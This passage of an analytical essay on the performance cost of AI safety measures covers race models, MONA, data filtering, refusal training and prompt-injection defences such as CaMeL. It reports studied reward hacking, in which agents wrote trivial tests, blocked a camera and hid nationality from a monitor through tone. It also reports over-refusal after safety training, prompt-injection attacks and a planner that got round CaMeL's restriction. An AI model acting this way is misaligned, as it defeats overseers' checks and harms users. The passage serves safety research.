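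If computing becomes so cheap that a developer buys four times as much for both purposes, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, that chance rises to 85 per cent when θ is 0.5, stays the same when θ is 1, and falls to 74 per cent when θ is 1.5.

This calculation keeps the division of spending fixed, but the direction of the result is the same when developers can change it, as they can in the model. Among identical developers, cheaper computing reduces risk if θ is less than α/β and increases risk if θ is greater. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving the model numerically for many parameter values, but did not prove it. Falling computing prices therefore won't necessarily make a restriction affordable. They make it cheaper to run a second model that monitors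 an agent, but also cheaper to run a stronger agent that may be harder to monitor.

Cheaper computing for a single developer also has mixed effects. A large enough subsidy puts that developer so far ahead of its rivals that it can spend heavily on safety, and the risk approaches zero. A modest subsidy can increase the risk. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, safety can be especially poor when one developer is only slightly ahead, because the others may drop precautions to try to catch up.

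Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. In a small market, more resources can reduce the risk, because firms can put resources into both speed and precautions. Above a critical number of firms, more resources increase the risk. Firms in these larger markets race to develop the technology even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

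Competition can also favour safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as an example, since few people would buy a fast but unsafe one. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear costs related to its safety, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition among these companies generally increases the model provider's investment in safety.

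This works only for harm that falls on customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fake intimate images as an example of harm to people who never bought the product. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI agents that divert computing power from their assigned work. Market prices discourage the diversion, but less so when it creates a risk of loss that everyone shares.

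### Fast races and slow transitions

These models combine delay, expense and lower quality into one or two quantities. Kokotajlo's scenarios show why a developer has to separate them.

In the fast scenario, where the first AI past a threshold wins, a developer can use an expensive restriction that somewhat reduces quality and still win, provided the system passes the threshold on time. Kokotajlo's example is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to train AI systems to imitate people and then increase their ability in stages. He rates it as fairly good on how soon it would be ready but weaker on cost and performance. The weaker performance doesn't matter above the threshold, and a project that close to success could probably attract enough investment to cover the cost. By the same reasoning, a box around an existing model suits a fast race better than Scientist AI does, because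 the box needs no new training run.

In the slow economic scenario, a year's delay hardly matters, but a small continuing disadvantage does. Suppose a safer design and a cheaper one each start with half of the world's AI activity. If the cheaper one grows by 10 per cent a year and the safer one by 8 per cent, the safer one's share falls to 37 per cent after 30 years. Kokotajlo therefore suggests that the best hope may be a moderate race to be first, which would leave enough time to make AI safe but not enough for more ruthless designs to take over.

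Even in a fast race, arriving first may be less decisive than Kokotajlo imagines. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories competing for commercial leadership, where each month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A laboratory 100 days behind two evenly matched rivals still has a 28 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. In Kokotajlo's fast scenario, the same delay is fatal to a laboratory's chances. Neither figure comes from data. Gan chose the value of a month's lead so that the laboratories in the model would put half their computing into research.

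### Slowing down together

In Gan's model, a catastrophe ends the profits of all three laboratories, so each has some reason to slow down. But each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and keeps all the advantage of arriving early. When all three race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the speed that maximised their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

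If only one laboratory slows to that speed, its rivals cut the share of computing they devote to research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent as large as the one under the common rule, and it requires the cautious laboratory to give up much of its chance of winning.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Other assumptions matter as much, such as the value of a head start. Halving that value puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at 49 per cent, and doubling it puts the chance at 81 per cent.

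*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of it. When the danger is small relative to profits, the firms race. When it is large, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, meaning that the leader waits for safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

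Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced and by 10 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. They would be jointly better off keeping pace only if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year, enough to offset the 10 points of extra growth. Even above that level, a race may continue, because a firm that moves ahead alone also takes profits from its rival.

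Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, points out that the question of delayed responses doesn't arise in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams make a single choice. Jensen and colleagues also cite later work in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. For developers who can observe and respond to one another over several years, the case for openness is therefore stronger than *Racing to the Precipice* suggests.

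People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that this is true only when the risk is low. Suppose both sides have paused, which is worth 0 to each. A side that breaks the pause gets W if its AI turns out safe and loses D if it causes a disaster, which has probability q. It gains nothing by breaking the pause if

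q ≥ W/(W + D).

If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to make each side prefer to pause, as long as it is sure that the other will too. The main difficulty is therefore verifying that the other side has paused.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much harder it is for a state to pause alone than with its rival. In their model, a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while its rival races only if a disaster were at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Between those values, a joint pause and a race are both stable,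 and which one happens depends on trust.

An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that rivals' behaviour matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the condition. People chose the unsafe option about as often with a 90 per cent maximum as with a 60 per cent one. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to do the same when they were behind. The researchers found these last two patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned tests failed. The risk also fell only on the player who took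 it, unlike a catastrophe that harms everybody.

Race models can't show how much performance an oracle or boxed design loses, because they take that loss as an input. The modeller has to choose values for μ, θ or a month's head start, and nobody has measured these for real developers. The models also assume that developers know the risks and respond to them rationally. They are more useful for showing which conditions make a given loss tolerable, such as few rivals, low enmity, or a prize that doesn't depend heavily on finishing first.

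### Paying the tax only on risky actions

A developer can also reduce the loss by applying a restriction selectively. Most of an agent's actions, such as reading a file or correcting a spelling mistake, can't cause a catastrophe. Suppose a very safe design costs 20 times as much per action as an ordinary one, and the developer uses it for only 1 per cent of actions. The total cost is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19

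times the cost of the ordinary design, an increase of 19 per cent. In general, if a design costs m times as much and handles a fraction f of the actions, the tax is f(m − 1). Even a design that costs 100 times as much adds only about 10 per cent if it handles one action in 1,000.

However, the developer first has to recognise the risky actions. Suppose an automatic filter catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It then sends 5.9 per cent of all actions to the expensive design, and the tax rises from 19 to 112 per cent, mostly because of false alarms. The filter also misses some risky actions. If an agent takes a million actions, 10,000 of them risky, the ordinary design will carry out 500 of the risky ones.

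An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. At the payments company, it might raise the limit for automatic refunds, register a new customer account and schedule a batch of refunds, which together could send the company's money to a thief. A filter that checks one action at a time would miss this, just as a guardrail can approve 500 answers whose small risks add up.

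The developer could instead use the expensive design for every job that includes a risky action. If each job has 50 actions and the risky 1 per cent are spread at random, 39 per cent of jobs contain at least one. The total cost is then about 8.5 times that of the ordinary design, rather than 1.19 times. That is still less than half the cost of using the expensive design for everything.

Developers can avoid much of this by rearranging the work so that risky actions happen in few places. Companies already do this with staff by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else send them requests. The payments company could likewise let ordinary agents prepare refunds and have one expensive, heavily checked system issue them. That system would need to see the history behind each request, and the ordinary agents must have no other way to move money. Selective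 safety therefore depends on a well-designed box. It works better for payments, which pass through one point, than for advice or research, where the harmful step may be hard to locate.

### Rules that bind every rival

If safety restrictions burden all developers equally, none of them loses its place to a less careful rival. Gan's common rule has this effect because it limits every laboratory's speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Even if the Accord led every laboratory to raise the share of computing it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the modelled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories would respond by racing faster.

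In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute and one of Roussel's co-authors, proposes a rule for all developers. It would prohibit systems that combine all three of high autonomy, generality, and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying and says those with two need more care. AlphaGo would be legal because it is highly capable but narrow, and so would a very knowledgeable oracle that takes no actions. The rule would therefore ban the main kind of system that oracles and tools are supposed to lose to.

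People would still lose the benefits that only the prohibited systems could provide. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that society "may lose surprisingly little", because researchers with powerful tools can do much of the same work. It acknowledges slower cures for diseases as a real drawback but doesn't estimate the delay.

Aguirre would enforce the rule largely by controlling computing power. Developers would have to report how much they use, and governments would set hard limits on the amount used for training and operation. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies and through security features in the chips.

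But a limit on computing doesn't restrict autonomy. As Tallinn told Karnofsky, a short loop of code can turn a tool into an agent, so the same model could be used in a legal oracle or an illegal agent. Liability would partly close this gap. An appendix to Keep the Future Human proposes strict liability for anyone who trains or runs a highly general, capable and autonomous system, which would make them liable for its harms even if they weren't at fault. Weaker systems, and those that use less than a tenth of the permitted computing, could be exempt. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company from adding the loop, but compensation couldn't undo the harm from a catastrophe.

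Better algorithms also weaken the limit. If developers need half as much computing each year to reach a given ability, governments would have to lower the limit about a thousandfold over ten years just to keep that ability out of reach. Another appendix to *Keep the Future Human* proposes letting an international agency lower it. Aguirre's *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?* argues that such rules won't work forever, because distinguishing work on tools from work on the prohibited systems will get harder as hardware improves.

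The rule must also apply internationally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between countries. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker argues that a treaty would have to cover the whole world, and to stop development early because nobody knows at what point it becomes dangerous. Even if everyone signed, developers would still have an incentive to cheat. One that secretly exceeded the limit while the others kept to it would gain a lead, and its rivals would have no reason to respond because they could not see it.

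## Experiments that restrict what a model learns

When a restriction applies during training, researchers can measure the lost performance by training one model with the restriction and one without, then giving both the same tests. The models of competition instead assume a value for this loss. Researchers have made such comparisons for systems rewarded only for their next step, language models trained without certain dangerous text, and models trained to refuse harmful requests.

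### Rewarding one step at a time

A system trained by reinforcement learning may earn high rewards in a way its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Some hacks take several steps, and an early step can look harmless while making a later cheat possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a form of myopic training meant to prevent these longer hacks even if nobody can detect them. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

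An ordinary system learns to choose the action a in situation s that has the highest value of

r(s, a) + (expected sum of later rewards),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

An overseer, either a person or another AI model, scores the action by estimating how much it will help with the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out. The system can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. BoMAI, the boxed design described earlier, also gets no reward for events after its episode ends, but MONA cuts off the reward after every step and doesn't need a sealed room.

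In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each an input paired with an expected output, and another model rewarded it if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and received a second reward if the program passed those tests. Neither reward depended on whether the tests covered difficult cases.

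If the problem is to sort a list, the model could write ten tests in which the list is already in order. All ten would be correct, but a program that returns its input unchanged would pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforces the earlier choice of easy tests. Under MONA, only the first reward reinforces that choice, and it is no higher for easy tests than for hard ones.

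The ordinary system learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, for example by giving them all the same correct output. It earned more reward than the MONA system, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests, the measure a customer would care about. Farquhar and colleagues trained each version ten times, with the same two rewards in both. MONA's gain may be a different size in ordinary use, because the researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

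A simpler test uses a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first. An honest solution that takes 8 moves would earn 0.92, while a cheat that takes 25 moves would earn 1.75.

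In DeepMind's released data, as summarised in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

However, the overseer in that experiment was a calculation based on how good each move actually was for the intended solution. Heath replaced it with models that had to learn which moves to approve. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to short training, since that run had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. The low score is therefore weak evidence that an imperfect overseer ruins performance. In DeepMind's tests with deliberately inaccurate approval, the agent did better when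 it could also plan several steps ahead. Some planning horizons were long enough to solve the task but too short for the cheat.

A third experiment shows why the overseer must not see the outcome. A model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary system learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

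MONA scored lower, but roughly as high as possible without using nationality, so it lost only the accuracy that came from breaking the rules. The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model went on to decide the loan, which shows that an overseer who learns from outcomes can teach the system to cheat as well as teach it what works.

Systems trained with MONA miss good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol at first looked like a blunder to top players, who later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it. Because winning is an exact measure of success in Go, the restriction would reduce skill there without preventing any misconduct.

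The payments company could lose a useful fix in a similar way. Suppose an agent learns over hundreds of faults that restarting an apparently unrelated service stops the double charges. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the restart because it works, but MONA would do so only if an engineer could see in advance why it might help.

A better overseer reduces this loss. Because approval is needed only during training, the company could ask a research team to assess proposed actions, or let traders bet on how useful they will be. The finished agent doesn't wait for a person, so the delay Gwern calculated from Amdahl's law affects development rather than every job. But a cleverer overseer can bring back the original problem. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score and so lead the overseer to approve the cheating.

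MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that take a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with it, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. Those are also the systems whose good ideas the overseer would most often fail to recognise.

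### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can also delete text about a dangerous subject before they train a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can easily undo most safety training in them.

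The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strictest version deleted every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the total. Milder versions passed some or all of these documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Building and running the most compute-intensive version added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. The unfiltered model averaged 39.7 per cent and the four filtered ones 29.9 to 31.0. The filters removed 59 to 67 per cent of the knowledge, measured as the score above guessing. On four tests of general ability, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1 per cent and the filtered ones 55.5 to 57.9. All four filtered models scored 0.1 to 1.8 points lower than the unfiltered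 one on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. With only one model per filter, differences this small could be due to chance.

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, unless its developer also limits what the agent can access.

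This weakness could help legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the dangerous facts in a separate database and open it only to trusted customers. A vaccine laboratory would lose little, and everyone else would use the filtered model without the database. This protection works only while the company controls access to the model, because anyone who downloads it can supply the facts themselves.

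Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted only the tokens (words or parts of words) that concerned the unwanted subject and kept the rest of each document. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, which borders on medicine, and no worse in other subjects. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about thirty.

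These experiments succeeded by making the models useless for medicine. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer who filtered out a subject that is actually dangerous would have to accept similar failures in legitimate work that depends on it. The general scores don't include this loss because the researchers treated the removed subject as something the model should not know.

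Filtering training data can also make a model less useful to people the filter was not meant to restrict. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They then compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the filter reduced the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left the results for other proteins almost unchanged.

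Most of the reduction came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The reduction for the influenza family was only 0.018. Deleting every known viral protein thus made the model much less useful for HIV research but barely weakened its predictions about influenza, one of the pathogens that most concern biosecurity researchers.

The loss is also cheap to reverse. Further training on the removed proteins restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered language models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on related biology text, much longer than models with other safeguards did, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this training would also cost less than $100. Getting suitable data may be a greater obstacle than paying for computing, since the biology and other test materials that O'Brien's team drew on cost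 over $200,000 to produce. A laboratory or an attacker that already had the right viral data could restore the ability it needed.

Filtering suits some subjects much better than others. A company can sell a general chatbot with little knowledge of how to enhance viruses. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that strong coding skills are valuable to legitimate users and also useful for cyberattacks. If the payments company bought a model trained without any text about security flaws, the model would be poor at finding them in the company's own software.

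Filtering also seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any particular fact, so no small set of documents is responsible for these behaviours. In some earlier experiments, models trained on less toxic text were easier to trick into harmful answers, perhaps because they were worse at recognising such answers.

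Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. After the same refusal training, a model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps hazardous sentences in the training text and puts a special marker before them. In its experiments, models that retained more knowledge of the hazardous subject refused more precisely.

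The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Rathi and Radford's model had to refuse a whole subject, so it only needed to detect unfamiliar material. Their filtered models were also worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model that should answer a nurse's question about an infection but refuse a request to make it more contagious must have learned enough about the subject to tell the two requests apart.

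### Training reasoning models to refuse

Most developers leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They trained three 32-billion-parameter models, all built from the same Qwen model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. Of the two data sets they used, DirectRefusal gave the same short thought before each refusal, while SafeChain contained longer reasoning.

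The table compares accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, with the share of harmful questions that the models answered harmfully. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
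| DeepSeek-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal reduced accuracy by about 15 points in two of the models and 23 in the third. For s1.1-32B, the average over GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent, lower than the 40.8 per cent that the original Qwen model scored before it was trained to reason. DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors, so what Leike calls the development tax was negligible, but the lost accuracy was a very large performance tax.

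Huang and colleagues' own results are a reason to doubt their conclusion that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. SafeChain reduced LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8 points without making it any less harmful, so a gain in safety can't explain the lost accuracy. The model may instead have learned something incidental from the examples. After five passes through 1,000 refusals that all begin with the same short thought, it might also think too briefly about a physics problem.

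Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested a similar explanation. They suspected that safety examples harm a model when their writing style differs too much from its own. They had the model restate the reasoning and refusals in its own words before training it on them. If a restatement was rambling or included comments on the model's instructions, they used the original.

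A smaller relative of one of the earlier models, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests before safety training, 18.5 after training on the original DirectRefusal data, and 48.7 after training on the restated version. Restating the examples avoided 77 per cent of the loss. The share of harmful answers on one test fell from 55.1 per cent to 1.2 with the original data and 1.9 with the restated data. The restated data gave somewhat weaker protection against a set of prompts designed to trick the model, with 91.2 per cent of responses safe, compared with 98.8 per cent for the original data.

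Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning fell more when the training examples differed more from the model's usual output. Training on as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already identify harmful requests and that training mainly had to prompt it to refuse them. The benefit of restating the examples depended on the data. With another set, STAR-1, restating them raised the reasoning average only from 40.7 to 44.1 per cent, still 13.7 points below the starting level.

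Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training method as well as the data. After a short introduction to safe reasoning, their models practised on safety problems and ordinary reasoning problems together, using reinforcement learning. At each step, a program calculated one adjustment to the model's parameters that would improve safety, g, and another that would improve reasoning, h. If the two conflicted, it replaced g with

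g − ((g · h)/|h|²) h.

This method removes the part of the safety adjustment that would worsen reasoning. Suppose a model has two parameters, the direction that improves reasoning is h = (1, 0), and the safety adjustment is g = (−3, 4). Lowering the first parameter would worsen reasoning, so the program changes the adjustment to (0, 4). The remaining adjustment improves safety and, if the step is small enough, doesn't reduce performance on the reasoning problems used in training. It may still reduce performance on other skills.

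The models' average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge hardly changed. The average went from 45.9 to 47.4 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 per cent.

Sun and colleagues overstate the result when they say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent. The average fell by only 0.7 points because it covers five tests, and three of the others improved slightly. Without the correction to conflicting adjustments, the model scored only 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 2.5 points lower in mathematics, so the correction accounts for only part of the difference from earlier methods.

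Refusals of harmless requests increased much more. Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmless prompts that may look dangerous, such as questions that contain an alarming word. The model refused 4.7 per cent of them before safety training and 47.7 per cent afterwards, or 22.3 per cent if the training included harmless examples that it should answer. Those examples also lowered its average score on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1. A reasoning test does not detect the increase in refusals, because it contains few questions that a cautious model would refuse. For the payments company, a refusal to explain how a thief might exploit a refund system could matter more than losing a point or two on a mathematics test.

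### Measured losses and necessary ones

For a fixed level of safety, the necessary loss is the smallest performance loss that any possible training recipe can achieve. An experiment measures the loss from one recipe, so apart from measurement error it gives an upper limit on the necessary loss. The original DirectRefusal training reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 39.3 points, and the restated examples reduced it by 9.1. If the two levels of safety are close enough to treat as equal, about 30 of the 39.3 points were unnecessary, and the other 9 might be as well.

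Even many failed attempts to avoid a loss of capability can't prove that the loss is unavoidable, because the next training method may do better. Proving it requires an argument about the restriction itself, such as the inequality that limits a quantilizer's chance of finding a rare solution. A similar argument applies to MONA, because a system can't learn from a later success that never affects its reward. Another applies to data filtering, because a model can't recall a fact that it never read and can't work out from other facts. Legitimate users then can't get that fact from the model either.

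There is no comparable argument that refusal training makes a model worse at mathematics, because a model can refuse to help a poisoner and still solve an equation. Some loss is unavoidable when the model can't determine the purpose of a request. If a chemistry teacher and a poisoner send the same message, the model has to answer both or refuse both. Giving verified users access to such answers could reduce that loss, but better reasoning alone could not.

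A measured loss of zero can understate the real loss. General benchmarks missed the damage to HIV research and the refusal of harmless questions, and the cheating system in the programming experiment earned a higher reward than the honest one. A comparison should therefore include tests for the loss that each restriction is most likely to cause.

Results from small models may also change with scale. In both filtering studies that varied model size, the loss in the removed subject grew as models became larger, because unfiltered models improved faster. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. If that pattern continues, filtering would remove more of the intended knowledge from stronger models without much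 damage elsewhere. But a much stronger language model might reconstruct missing facts from related subjects, which a model with 1.8 billion parameters could hardly do.

MONA could reduce performance more at larger scales for a different reason. The overseer in Camera Dropbox knew the best plan, so the agent lost nothing by relying on the overseer's judgment. As systems become more capable than their overseers, the overseers may recognise a smaller share of good plans. An experiment in which the overseer already knows the answer can't show how quickly that share falls.

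The one refusal-training result from a much larger model comes from Sun and colleagues, who applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell only from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent. This is encouraging, but MMLU was the only general test they reported for it, and stronger models have appeared since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The best agents of late 2026 can complete a week's work, which requires recovering from errors and keeping track of a large project. None of these experiments measured how the training affects such work, and most of the models were too weak to attempt it.

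## Experiments that restrict what an agent can reach

A developer can also leave a model as it is and restrict the files, services and commands it can reach while it works. Any loss of capability is fairly easy to measure, because the same model can attempt the same tasks with and without the restrictions. Most published comparisons concern prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives this material and the user's request as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, so it may carry out the attacker's instructions with the user's access rights.

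### How AgentDojo measures the loss

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of these comparisons use. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and gives the agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Each simulation also has a list of attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same simulation gives 629 attack cases. A later version adds eight goals to the office simulation, which raises the total to 949.

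Ordinary program code checks the result, for instance whether the payment reached the right account. A language model could judge more flexibly, but an injected instruction might fool it too. The code produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent still does the user's task properly. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

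An agent's attack success rate means little without a measure of how well it does the user's tasks, since an agent that can't send email will never leak anything by email. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

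CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts the barrier inside the agent. It consists of two language models and an interpreter that runs the agent's plan. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

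The first model, the planner, receives only the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets an address from it and sends a reminder to that address. The interpreter runs the program. To get the address, it passes the email to the other model, the reader, which has no tools and may return only an email address. The planner receives neither the email nor the address.

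If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an ordinary agent might follow it. In CaMeL, only the reader processes that instruction, and the reader can't forward anything. The program has no forwarding step, and nothing in the email can add one.

The attacker can still try to make the reader return the wrong address. The two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 was open to this attack, as the DeepMind team pointed out. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels the email as untrusted and passes the label on to everything derived from it, including the address. Before sending, it applies a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. It sends the reminder if Bob's address is already on the user's list, and otherwise asks the user to approve the address.

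The division can also improve privacy. Reading an address out of an email is easier than writing the program, so a small model on the user's own computer can do it. The company that hosts the planner then never sees the email.

The fixed plan makes other requests impossible. If the user writes "do what Bob asks in his last email", the planner can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. A plan may contain branches, such as one for an email with an address and one for an email without, but the planner has to write every branch in advance. A fixed plan would be particularly unsuited to finding the cause of the payments company's double charges. An engineer or an ordinary agent reads one error record and uses it to decide which file to open next, whereas CaMeL's planner would have to write out the whole search before seeing the first record.

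*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, who acknowledge that their secure designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They consider the trade-off worthwhile.

A planner can sometimes get around the restriction. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with its policies switched off and asked it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that took each instruction and called the matching tool. This made the task possible, but it also let anyone who could alter the file give the agent instructions, and two attacks succeeded that way.

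### Measured losses

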